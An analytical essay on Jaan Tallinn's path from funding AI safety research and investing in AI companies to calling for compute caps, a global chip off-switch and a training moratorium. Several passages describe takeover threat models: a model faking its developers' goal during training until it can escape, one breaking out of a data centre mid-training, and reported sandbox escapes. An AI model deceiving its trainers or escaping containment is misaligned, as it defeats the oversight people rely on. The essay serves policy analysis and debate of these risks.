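# Jaan Tallinn's move from funding AI safety research to calling for government limits on AI

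## What Tallinn funded and said about government before ChatGPT

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor, best known as a founding engineer of Skype, the internet calling service. He grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia, studied physics, and made computer games for about a decade. He then built the file-sharing program Kazaa, and later Skype, with the entrepreneurs Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis. He told Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, that he sold his shares when eBay bought Skype in September 2005. He has since used his fortune to fund organisations that study how advanced AI could go wrong and to invest in technology companies, a few of which build advanced AI.

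Tallinn is concerned about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some people try to reduce this risk through technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Others work on AI governance, which includes research, advice and advocacy on the rules and institutions that control AI. Since 2023 Tallinn's public statements have centred on governance, particularly the limits he thinks governments should impose. How large a change this is depends on his position before November 2022, when the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT.

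### The argument that persuaded him

In 2007 Tallinn came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist in California who warned that machines smarter than humans could end human civilisation. According to a 2018 Popular Science profile, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn wrote a program to collect more than a thousand of Yudkowsky's articles and posts, and spent most of a year reading them on his phone. He then wrote to Yudkowsky, and the two talked for four hours in a café in Millbrae, near San Francisco airport. Afterwards Tallinn gave $5,000 to the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

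Accounts differ on what changed his mind. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) dates the meeting to March 2009 and describes Tallinn as a sceptic until then. But in his email before the meeting, Tallinn already called preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence "one of the top tasks for humanity", so his reading had probably mostly convinced him by then. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces the worry to Tallinn's investment in the London AI company DeepMind, which can't be right because DeepMind only started in 2010. Tallinn told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that Yudkowsky's institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

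Tallinn said in 2018 that the idea that mattered most to him was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and then uses its greater ability to improve the design again. The mathematician I. J. Good formulated the idea in 1965, and Yudkowsky developed it in essays and blog posts. Yudkowsky argued that human knowledge also builds on itself, but the brain that makes the discoveries has stayed much the same for ten thousand years. An AI able to rewrite its own workings would have no such fixed part. According to the summary of his 2008 post in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, such a process should either stall or accelerate rapidly, and is very unlikely to even roughly match the pace of human progress.

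If each round of redesign yields *k* times the gain of the round before, steady progress requires *k* to stay very close to 1. When *k* is 0.5, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds twice the first one, while at 1.5 the tenth round alone yields about 38 times as much as the first. The argument's weak point is that it doesn't establish what *k* is or that it stays constant, and improvements may well get harder to find once the easy ones are gone.

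Runaway improvement threatens people only if the resulting system pursues something they don't want and they can't stop it. Tallinn pictured an accident in an AI laboratory in which a system learning how to learn suddenly gets good at it and nobody can turn it off. By 2018 he had added a slower scenario, in which ordinary deep learning might produce systems at or above human level that remain opaque even to themselves. Humans would then no longer be the best planners on the planet, even without a sudden jump in ability in a laboratory. He said he looked for a bug in each argument and, if he found none, gave the argument some probability.

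A donor who saw a laboratory accident as the main danger would have reason to fund research. The people writing the code are best placed to prevent such an accident, and a regulator would probably act too late.

### Grants to many small organisations

In 2018 Tallinn described his giving over the previous decade as an attempt to cultivate diversity. If capable people wanted to work on existential risk, he gave them seed money, and if they stayed and became productive, he gave them more. He supported between 10 and 20 organisations and projects in that time. Popular Science reported that by 2018 he had given more than $600,000 to MIRI and more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The researchers he funded were working on ways to confine a powerful AI system, teach it human values, or build an off switch it would have no reason to disable.

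He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and gave it close to $200,000. CSER studies climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as AI, though Tallinn called the other subjects "gateway drugs" that might draw academics towards AI, the subject he cared about. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark leads. Tallinn also brought his reputation to both institutions. Price has said that he had heard the arguments about AI risk many times before, and took them seriously only when someone known for practical software work did.

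In 2017 Tallinn decided to give much more. His half-joking reason was that the human economy might well not survive the arrival of human-level AI, in which case there was no point in still holding a fortune when money lost its meaning. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* committed him to give, in each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. He kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, so the pledge rose and fell with his means, and using the year's lowest price kept it affordable after a crash. In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, which set the minimum at $14.4 million, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports grants of $22 million.

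Tallinn reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* that most of the 2020 grants went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He explained SFF's unusual way of dividing money in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). A committee of recommenders investigates the applicants. Each recommender separately estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and the recommenders then debate their differences without having to agree. The funders study those debates and rate the recommenders. A program then allocates the budget in simulated steps of $1,000. Each $1,000 goes from a funder to the recommender that funder currently values most, and then to that recommender's best remaining use for it. The recommenders don't know their budgets in advance, so their estimates have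 to make sense for a budget of any size. SFF's grants therefore reflect the recommenders' judgement as well as Tallinn's, and a shift in what SFF supports is only indirect evidence of a shift in his own views.

### Investments in AI companies

Tallinn's investments are harder to reconcile with his stated principles. In 2018 he said that the organisations he supported were almost entirely non-profits, because anyone who pursues both profit and the good of the world has to trade one against the other. He was dismissive of companies that proposed to turn fundamental AI research into a commercial advantage. Yet he had been an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and had sat on its board. In 2021 he led the first large funding round of another such company.

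In the Future of Life Institute podcast of April 2021, Tallinn explained why he invested in AI companies. He made some small investments to gain access, joking that he invested so that he could hang around in the companies' kitchens and talk about the dangers, and adding that he had literally done so. He made larger investments to displace other investors' money, reasoning that a promising AI company would find funding with or without him. Venture capital firms manage other people's savings and owe them the highest return, whereas someone investing a private fortune can accept a loss. If a company's founders decided that a military contract was a bad idea, an investor like Tallinn could give up the profit. He trusted founders more than professional managers because many of those building potentially dangerous technology were themselves worried about it.

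The argument holds only if the money would have come anyway and the founders stay in control and stay worried. A friendly early shareholder can do little to keep them in control or worried once the company needs far larger sums.

A month later Anthropic (2021) announced that Tallinn had led its $124 million Series A, the company's first major sale of shares. The new company's founders had worked on OpenAI's language models, and it said it would spend the money on computationally intensive research into large AI systems that people could steer and interpret. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Tallinn also invested in the next round, the Series B, which Anthropic said was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

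Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his philosophy had been to "displace money that doesn't care", and that he had had mixed feelings about Anthropic. He welcomed a company focused on safety, but saw founding one as also "proliferation", because another competitor could speed up the race. He didn't take a board seat, and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, to represent his worries. The displacement policy is on record from before the deal. The worry about proliferation comes from the Semafor interview, two years after the deal, in which he also said that his whole strategy, "Plan A", had failed, so hindsight may have sharpened that worry. He had kept more distance from OpenAI. Kahn lists him among its early backers, but Semafor, which gives more detail, reports that he offered to pay for safety research there but put no money in.

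### What he said about government

Tallinn was writing about regulation by 2015, but mostly about its history. Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, credited "treaties and protocols" with steering research on earlier dangerous technologies, including recombinant DNA and synthetic viruses. For AI he recommended more safety research. His model was a report, written by Manhattan Project scientists six months before the first atomic bomb test, on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

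Explaining his reasoning more fully to Edge at about the same time, he argued that technology mostly does good because the market rewards developers who make what people want. He said the market would no longer guide a technology this way once it became powerful enough, or if armies developed it outside the market. Something else would then have to guide it, but he thought it was too early to say what, and again asked for research.

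By 2018 Tallinn was thinking about how to bring rival states into one discussion of AI. The Asilomar Principles, a list of AI guidelines he had helped draw up the year before, included a principle on human rights, which he thought could keep China out. He proposed describing AI as an environmental risk, since machines don't need the narrow range of temperatures that keeps people alive. States could agree to keep the planet habitable without giving up their political systems.

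Tallinn's most direct work with government in these years was on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission set up the group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment, according to Avin and Belfield's *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. Avin and Belfield wrote from CSER, which Tallinn had co-founded, so his own institute was advising a group he sat on. Tallinn has said that he served for two years, and the biography in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* (2020) already puts his membership in the past, which suggests a term from about mid-2018 to mid-2020. In 2021 he recalled an unproductive battle between members concerned with AI as it was and members concerned with what it might become, but he mentioned no rule that he had pressed for. He had also sat on the Estonian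 President's Academic Advisory Board, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge.

Tallinn gave his clearest statement on regulation from this period in a July 2019 Palladium interview, *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*. He argued that a state can hardly regulate algorithms, because it is difficult to monitor what a processor is running. But governments could control large concentrations of computing power much as they control nuclear materials, because the number of processors and the energy they draw are hard to hide, even from satellites. The amount of computing also mattered to him because, as he suggested in a "funny metaphor", the time humanity had left might be better measured in computer clock cycles than in years. The interviewer, Wolf Tivy, pointed out that regulating computing power would reach far beyond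 advanced AI, to everything Facebook and Google do with their data centres. Tallinn did not seem to mind, since he saw Facebook's effect on its users as an early case of the same problem.

Tallinn was fairly sure that preparing to regulate computing power was a good idea, but unsure about actually regulating it. "I'm not saying that we should regulate it right now," he said. He wanted the controls ready for a time when "things are starting to get out of hand".

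His forecasts help explain his patience. Barring some other catastrophe, his median date for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, was in the 2040s, though he put the chance that it would arrive within ten years above 1 per cent. He thought it "pretty much hopeless" to try to bring governments up to speed if only ten years remained, but that slow work on institutions could be very valuable if there were 50 or 70. He also had some confidence in the companies. He vouched for the safety staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, but criticised Google Brain, then Google's other AI laboratory, for having none.

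In the Palladium interview, Tallinn said that governments should control computing power if AI started to get out of hand, but that they would not be ready if AI was coming soon. Someone who held both views in 2019 and later came to expect AI much sooner could reasonably have given up on governments or started to press them hard.

In April 2021, Tallinn told the Future of Life Institute that regulation was "very possibly" the way to deal with AI systems that manipulate people, and that the technology industry should not have completely free rein. He was concerned that people training large models had told him they still saw no diminishing returns from adding computing power, and he wanted to resist commercial and military pressures to "buy us more time" for alignment research. But he thought "inside work" with AI researchers was more productive than a public campaign modeled on environmentalism,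 and he expected individual engineers to cooperate more easily than institutions. Before ChatGPT, then, he already had the idea of limiting computing power and wanted more time, but he treated both as things to prepare for and was not yet asking any government to act on them.

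## What he has asked governments to do since 2023

### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-4, then its most capable model, FLI published an open letter. The institute had previously called for debate about AI, but it now asked AI companies to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, in a way that others could verify, and to use the time to set up a safety framework. If the companies wouldn't agree, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

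The halt would have covered only frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies could have kept selling GPT-4 and training smaller systems. Tallinn stressed this in 2024 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, saying that FLI had asked for a moratorium on "frontier experiments" and not on AI as a whole. FLI also wrote that powerful systems should be developed only once people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. It did not say how to judge that confidence, so a government enforcing the pause would have had to decide when training could resume.

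The writer Calum Chace reports in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast* that Tallinn was seeking a longer pause than the letter asked for, perhaps an indefinite one. FLI had debated an indefinite pause but chose six months for tactical reasons. Comparing only the letter with Tallinn's 2026 demands therefore overstates how much his position changed.

Chace doubted that a pause would achieve much, and Tallinn accepted that six months would probably not be enough to make large language models provably safe. In its answer, *Policymaking in the Pause*, FLI asked for more money for alignment research and for strict monitoring and regulation of the leading companies. On this view, the pause was mainly a chance to write the rules that would follow it, though six months is very little time to pass such laws.

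Chace also objected that an indefinite pause would sacrifice the benefits of advanced AI, which many people believe could include an end to poverty and disease. Work on other kinds of AI could continue, but he considered large language models by far the most promising. Tallinn held that the companies were in a "suicide race", and if he is right, the size of the benefits hardly matters. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely would want to weigh that risk against the cures and discoveries that a long pause would delay, but Chace does not report Tallinn doing so.

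The companies didn't pause. Tallinn told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded hadn't signed the letter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

### A cap on training compute

A ban on models "more powerful than GPT-4" is awkward to enforce, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is easier to control. A company plans it in advance, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. Tallinn had already suggested in 2019 that governments could regulate large concentrations of computing power. In April 2023 he told Semafor that the best thing governments could do was to cap the compute companies may use to train new models.

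According to Chace, Tallinn also hoped that within a few months the US government would make all AI labs register, and would then forbid any model that needed more than 10^25 FLOP. He wanted the cap to last long enough for people to work out how to stop the race, but he had no date or measurable condition for lifting it.

A common rule of thumb helps estimate which models such a cap would cover. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Two of the six are for predicting the text, and four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, which by this rule took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which by the same rule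 took nearly 4 × 10^25. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but outside researchers have estimated about 2 × 10^25.

Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that an Anthropic co-founder said most 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Under a cap of 10^25 | Under a cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10^23 | allowed | allowed |
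| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 (estimate) | forbidden | allowed |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | about 4 × 10^25 | forbidden | allowed |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | depends on the model | allowed |

If the estimate for GPT-4 is roughly right, Tallinn's cap was stricter than FLI's letter. The letter would have stopped companies from going beyond the level of GPT-4, while the cap would have stopped them from training GPT-4 again in the same way. A cap of 10^26 would have allowed GPT-4, but also most of the 2026 Claude models, which are far more capable. The co-founder said "most", though, and the exceptions may well include the strongest models, so even the looser cap might have blocked those. The remark doesn't show how many Claude models exceed 10^25, but the larger ones probably do, since Meta had already used nearly four times that much compute in 2024.

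A fixed cap also weakens with time, because better algorithms and better data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. If that number falls by a factor of three every year, then after about two years a cap of 10^25 operations allows a model as capable as one that would have needed 10^26 at the start. To hold ability constant, the government would have to keep lowering the cap, to about 4 × 10^23 after three years, which is close to what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

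Cheaper chips and electricity let more people afford a run of 10^25 FLOP and make the equipment for it easier to hide, though they don't change how many operations a model needs. A cap that a few inspectors could enforce in 2023 would later need many more inspectors. This matters less if the cap is temporary, as Tallinn intended, but he didn't say what would replace it.

Reed Albergotti, who interviewed Tallinn for Semafor, didn't think any regulation could stop dangerous AI, because building it might soon take only a laptop. Training such a model on a laptop is a long way off. A laptop performing ten trillion operations a second would need about 32,000 years to reach 10^25 operations. Even if the number of operations needed fell threefold every year, it would take more than nine years before the same laptop could train an equally capable model within a year, although faster laptops would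 shorten the wait. Albergotti's point is much stronger for models that are already trained. Tallinn said in 2024 that "human comparable minds" now fit on a USB stick, and a cap on training does not restrict models that already exist.

Albergotti preferred that the US government hire top researchers and lead the development of AI. That might give the government more control, but it would not remove the danger Tallinn saw in training the models. He told Semafor he was not sure anyone should be training them.

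Chace raised the concern that some might ignore a limit, such as the governments of North Korea and Russia, crime syndicates and some billionaires. He expected large training runs to become harder to detect quickly. Tallinn conceded that enforcing a limit might one day require military action against an organisation or state that persisted in building the wrong kind of AI lab.

A cap also needs a rule about which operations count. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a related kind of industry-wide limit, based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches skills such as coding. He added that a company can make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that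 a cap on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be riskier. By OpenAI's figures, as Dina reports them, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 a loss of 0.902. A limit on loss would therefore have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much better at mathematics and coding.

A compute cap would have the same fault if it covered only pretraining. If it covered all training, companies would gain nothing by moving computation between stages, but they could still spend compute on making data. Tallinn discussed this possibility on Manifold and mentioned AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games without any human data. A company could use an existing model to produce excellent training text and then train a new model on it with less than 10^25 FLOP. The cap would be much weaker if the compute used to produce the text did not count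 towards it, and Tallinn did not specify in his brief proposal whether it would.

### The six priorities

By 2024 Tallinn had published a list of six measures, which Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* describes as his top priorities for reducing extinction risk from AI. When Hsu asked him what governments would do over the next five years if all went well, he went through the list. He presented the measures as standing rules with no end dates.

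Data-centre certification would require companies to train frontier models only in data centres that guarantee certain "invariants", properties that hold throughout training. Tallinn worried that a model might begin to simulate an agent that tries to break out of the data centre during the months of training before anyone has tested it. He knew of no guarantee against this, but he thought one possible guarantee was a limit on the number of steps over which any internal state can develop during training. He preferred to build such constraints into the hardware.

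Speed limits would restrict how fast AI systems run. Tallinn argued that an AI could be a million times faster than a person, and that people would be like plants in comparison. Under his proposed liability laws, responsibility for harm would pass back along the chain from the user to whoever could most easily have fixed the problem. Labelling requirements, which he considered the easiest of the six, would ensure that nobody could mistake an AI's output for a human's.

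He said little in the interview about veto committees, except that they were a more complicated idea about governance. The name suggests bodies that could forbid a decision, such as starting a large training run.

The global off-switch is the most ambitious measure. Tallinn took the idea from synthetic biology, where scientists make an engineered organism dependent on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature. Each AI chip would contain a protected component that would turn off the rest of the chip if it stopped receiving digitally signed messages. A runaway system could then be stopped without anyone having to find it. Tallinn called this a high-level sketch. The switch would not affect chips that lack the component, and governments would have to agree on who sends the messages, because the sender could shut down AI computing around the world.

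A critic who later debated Tallinn in an online forum thought the list put little or no pressure on AI companies. In the critic's view, labelling would inform the public but not slow anyone down, and lobbying had made good liability laws much harder to pass. The critic expected veto committees to fail, as supposedly independent boards and trusts at AI companies had, because companies can influence, restructure or ignore them. Companies might even welcome the more technical measures, comply for a while and undermine them later. The critic suggested that Tallinn instead fund coalitions of residents and campaigners to block the construction of large data centres.

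Tallinn thanked the critic, said that the page was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and passed the criticism to the people who were drafting one. He didn't defend the measures. The criticism that they are too soft seems fair for labelling but not for an off-switch, which would give governments more power over AI companies than anything else on the list. However, someone would have to design the switch and get it into nearly every advanced chip before it was needed.

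### Advisory roles

Tallinn's official positions since 2023 have let him put his views to governments but have given him no authority. The biography in SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), written for the Singapore Conference on AI, a government event that December, lists two current board positions, both with non-governmental organisations: the Center for AI Safety and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In 2024 he said on Manifold that he belonged to the United Nations' high-level advisory body on AI. He described this as more direct action than supporting researchers from afar, but said of the results only that "we'll see what happens there".

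### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 FLI published a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. Tallinn later described the statement in similar terms on Manifold, and said people would probably lose control of such a system.

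The statement has no time limit, and in that respect it is closer than the 2023 letter to what Tallinn had wanted all along. It is also narrower, because it would let companies keep training models more powerful than GPT-4 as long as those models were not superintelligent. That limit is hard to enforce, because a company can always say that its next model won't be superintelligent, and it may not know beforehand whether it will be. FLI didn't say which body would enforce the ban or judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. In a poll released with the statement, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible.

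By April 2026 Tallinn was trying to turn such opinions into political pressure. He told Hsu that his work with legislators had made little progress under the current US administration, and that he was now trying to create popular demand for rules. He accepted that a pause needed international coordination, and pointed out that China's government at least said it was open to this. When another interviewer asked about MIRI's campaign for a treaty, he said treaties would become easier once more countries realised how much trouble they were in, but he didn't endorse particular terms.

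### The moratorium of December 2026

In early December 2026 Tallinn went further in an interview with Laura Kuenssberg of the BBC. He warned of "extinction in the next few years" if people don't keep AI under control, and called for a moratorium on training AI models. He said AI was helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop". According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), which relays an Estonian report of the interview, he wanted people to use the pause to prepare their next steps more cautiously and with greater awareness.

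Existing models could stay in use. He had hinted at this in April, when he described a good future as one in which people slow down a lot and adopt the AI tools they already have. This partly answers Chace's worry about lost benefits, because people would give up only what better models might add.

Tallinn does not say in either report how long the moratorium would last, who would enforce it or what would end it. He also gives no threshold below which training would be allowed. Taken literally, his demand would stop a university from training a small translation program, which he presumably does not intend. It is less clear whether companies could retrain an existing model to fix a security flaw, and a government that allowed this would need a way to tell a repair from an improvement. Under a complete halt, companies could not get around the limit by training better models with fewer operations,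 as they could under the compute cap. Inspectors would still have to find anyone who trained models in secret.

Tallinn called it a step in the right direction when the Trump administration stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. In April he had praised Anthropic for voluntarily holding back a model called Mythos, and had called this the first serious counterexample to his view that companies would not regulate themselves. But blocking a release does little about the process Tallinn wants to stop, because by then the company has already trained the model and can still use it privately to help build the next one.

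Both news reports mention critics who see the industry's calls for regulation as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead. The same suspicion applies to a moratorium that leaves current models on sale, because newcomers could not train better ones and Tallinn is an investor in one of the leading developers. The moratorium would also hurt those developers, since they could no longer improve their products.

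Tallinn also told the BBC that he didn't think any government had realised what would happen in the next few years unless it acted. In April he had treated that realisation as the main thing missing for an international treaty, so by his own account the moratorium still lacked the political support it needed.

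## Why he says governments must act

Tallinn has not set out his case for government limits in one place, but he has given the parts of it in interviews since April 2023. Put together, they form an argument with five premises:

1. AI companies whose leaders worry in private avoid public steps that would address the worry (April 2023).
2. Competition leaves a company almost no freedom to slow down alone (April 2026).
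3. Training a frontier model is dangerous in itself, before anybody uses the model (April 2023).
4. The world spends more than a thousand times as much on making AI powerful as on making it safe (April 2026).
5. AI now speeds up the development of AI (December 2026).

He concludes that only governments can stop the race. His premises support only a weaker claim, that the companies ought to stop and won't do so by themselves. His conclusion also requires governments to be able and willing to stop them, and he has been much less sure of that.

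### What he said had failed

"Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor in April 2023, about five weeks after FLI published the pause letter. He complained that the companies he had backed, which had not signed the letter, were concerned in private but avoided acting in public. He also told Chace that most leaders of the main AI companies were somewhat sympathetic to FLI's arguments but didn't say so publicly. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast also in April, he said the companies made many sensible statements about caution and coordination but never said when they would slow down. He said the letter was partly meant to suggest a date, "how about now?"

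Anthropic, whose policy is not to sign petitions, replied that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. The policy is a fair answer to the complaint that it didn't sign, especially as the company also supported government oversight. But Anthropic could have paused without signing, and it went on training models. By 2026 the first premise was also out of date. Tallinn himself pointed out on Manifold that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos that January. If leaders say openly that they want to slow down and their companies still carry on, competition is a better explanation for it than reticence.

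Plan A was Tallinn's attempt to steer companies by investing in them. Its failure isn't direct evidence about technical alignment research, which he had funded separately. In long interviews in 2023, 2024 and 2026, he never said this research had failed or come too late. In 2023 he thought a pause would give it time. He mentioned a researcher's list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, and said people could do much of this work on older models. When asked whether he saw a promising way to stop an AI from exploiting the weaknesses of the people who judge its answers, he said no, but called it an open research question.

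He sounded less hopeful a year later. In May 2024 he told Manifold that he was switching from "just supporting AI safety research" to more direct action, including work on legislation and on mathematical proofs that a system is safe. He called safety research a "double-edged sword", because companies that understand their models better can also make them cheaper or more capable. In April 2026 he said that technical safety research was "comfortably or uncomfortably behind" the frontier and that much of it had helped companies improve their models. This was the closest he came to saying it was too late, but he said it in passing while arguing that the field needed a wider range of people. He seems to have turned to governments because safety research was too slow and also helped companies improve their models, while still thinking it worth doing.

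### Why companies don't stop by themselves

On Manifold in 2026, Tallinn said that AI companies "don't really have much free will". Each has to release the best model it can as fast as it can, because its revenue and investment depend on it. If one company slows down alone, it drops out of the race and the others continue. So every company might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but still prefer racing to stopping alone.

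Tallinn said that Hassabis once planned to escape this by having DeepMind build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead to work on safety. The plan might have worked with one dominant company, but then OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared. Staff and ideas move between the companies, so none of them stays far ahead for long.

In the 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz brought up a leaked Anthropic fundraising document. In it, the company reportedly planned to raise about $5 billion and warned that companies that fell behind in 2025 and 2026 might never catch up. Tallinn, who was a board observer at Anthropic, would not say whether the report was accurate, but he said that if it was, it was strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed". He had some sympathy for Anthropic's argument that researchers need the newest models to do the most useful alignment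 work. He called this a genuine dilemma, since producing each new model also carries a risk.

FLI asked for a six-month pause partly to test whether the companies could stop. The institute's leaders discussed the letter on 21 March 2023 and published it the next day, after the six-month figure had been added and removed over several drafts. Tallinn explained a few weeks later that if the companies agreed, everybody would learn that a pause was possible. Had FLI asked for an indefinite halt and the companies refused, people could have said that they would have accepted a shorter one. He also told Chace that a refusal would show that the competition was uncontrollable, and that six months was too short for China to overtake the United States.

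By April 2026, Tallinn said the deadline was partly meant to show that no pause was feasible without government intervention. This goes further than what he said in 2023 and may reflect hindsight. In April 2023 he still thought the letter might lead to a voluntary pause, and he gave both success and failure at least a 10% chance. But the two accounts are compatible, since the letter did ask governments to step in if the companies would not pause. The outcome showed that public pressure could not produce a voluntary pause in 2023. It is weaker evidence about a negotiated agreement with inspections, because nobody had offered the companies one.

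The best evidence against Tallinn's second premise is Anthropic's decision in spring 2026 to hold back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Tallinn had no direct part in the decision but hoped it would relieve the pressure on other AI companies.

Tallinn called the Mythos delay the first serious counterexample to his view, although he had told Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so one company's patience did not slow the race. This time a competitor did something similar. OpenAI set up a consortium called Daybreak for its own cybersecurity model, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026),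 which reprints a CNBC report. However, Anthropic had already trained Mythos and was letting partners use it, and about two months later it widely released Fable 5, a restricted version of a Mythos model. Companies can evidently delay a release without dropping out of the race, but the Mythos delay doesn't show whether they can also take the harder step of not training their next model.

### Why he thinks training has to stop

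Most technology regulation deals with how people use a technology, but Tallinn wants to limit the training of AI models because of how they are developed, a method he calls "summon and tame". A company first trains a model to predict an enormous amount of text, and the model acquires abilities that nobody chose. The developers examine it and train it to behave only afterwards. This works while the model is weak, but a sufficiently capable one might be impossible to tame, or might do harm before anyone tries.

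In his 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Tallinn said AI methods had become harder to understand. The expert systems of the 1980s followed rules people wrote by hand. Later programs learned from examples people had labelled, and today's models learn mostly from unlabelled data. Developers select a model by its behaviour, but very different motives can produce the same behaviour. He most feared a model that realises it is in training and acts out the goal its developers want until it can escape.

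Tallinn guessed that each tenfold increase in training compute carried a 1 to 50 per cent risk of ending all human life, and he used the geometric mean, about 7 per cent, as a single estimate. Asked about GPT-4, he said that, given what he knew beforehand, it would have been unreasonable to put the risk below 1 per cent. He said humanity could perhaps go through five or six more tenfold increases, after which it would be more likely dead than not.

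This last claim doesn't follow from his own figure. If each step carries the same risk *p*, the chance of surviving *n* steps is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 7 per cent, the total risk is about 35 per cent after six steps and doesn't pass 50 per cent until the tenth. To reach even odds after five or six steps, *p* would have to be between 11 and 13 per cent. That is inside his range, but the range is too wide to support the claim, because reaching even odds would take 69 steps at 1 per cent and only one at 50 per cent.

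Measuring risk by compute also has a problem. On the estimates already given, GPT-4 and most of the 2026 Claude models differ by less than a factor of ten in compute, although the newer models are far more capable. Either most of that improvement was much safer than Tallinn feared or, as he would presumably say, compute is a poor measure of the danger. In April 2026 he said that AI systems had already escaped in several cases from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. Those cases support his worry about control, but they don't show that a model can break out during its initial training.

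The fourth premise, about money, comes from an exchange on Manifold that month. Tallinn estimated that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, including energy, and at most $1 billion on safety research. Hsu suggested a ratio of 1,000 to 1, and Tallinn said it was probably higher. He added that the ratio depends on what counts as safety. It also depends on what counts as making AI more powerful, since some of the $1 trillion pays for computers that answer customers' questions. But if only a tenth of that money went towards better models, the ratio would still be 100 to 1.

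Tallinn thinks safety research often ends up making AI more capable, so he can't rely on more safety funding alone to correct the lopsided ratio. If he is right, extra money could speed up capabilities work, which is already ahead, and that makes a limit on the companies more attractive than a larger research budget.

Most recently, he has stressed the fifth premise. In 2023 he thought AI that could develop AI better than any human researcher was still to come, and that people should refuse to delegate that work. By April 2026 he said AI had begun to develop AI. Coding agents were building the software needed to train the next generation of models, and chip designers were using AI to design the chips that would run them. He asked listeners to picture an AI company that automates one job after another, including the chief executive's, until no people are left and the company keeps developing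 AI.

He compared the feedback to an epidemic, in which infections cause more infections. In December 2026 he told the BBC that this feedback was making capabilities grow exponentially. That claim, like his original argument about recursive self-improvement, depends on whether improvements get harder to find. But the exact growth curve matters less to the case for government action than the loss of human control over that growth. People can still switch AI off because it can't build or maintain its own infrastructure, but Tallinn expects economic pressure to remove people from that work too unless somebody counteracts it.

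### Whether governments can do it

In April 2026, Tallinn described the global situation as a game with four players: the AI companies, the US government, the Chinese government and the rest of the world. He considered the US government the most powerful player but "deeply conflicted", because almost all its economic and competitive advantage in AI comes from the companies it would have to restrain.

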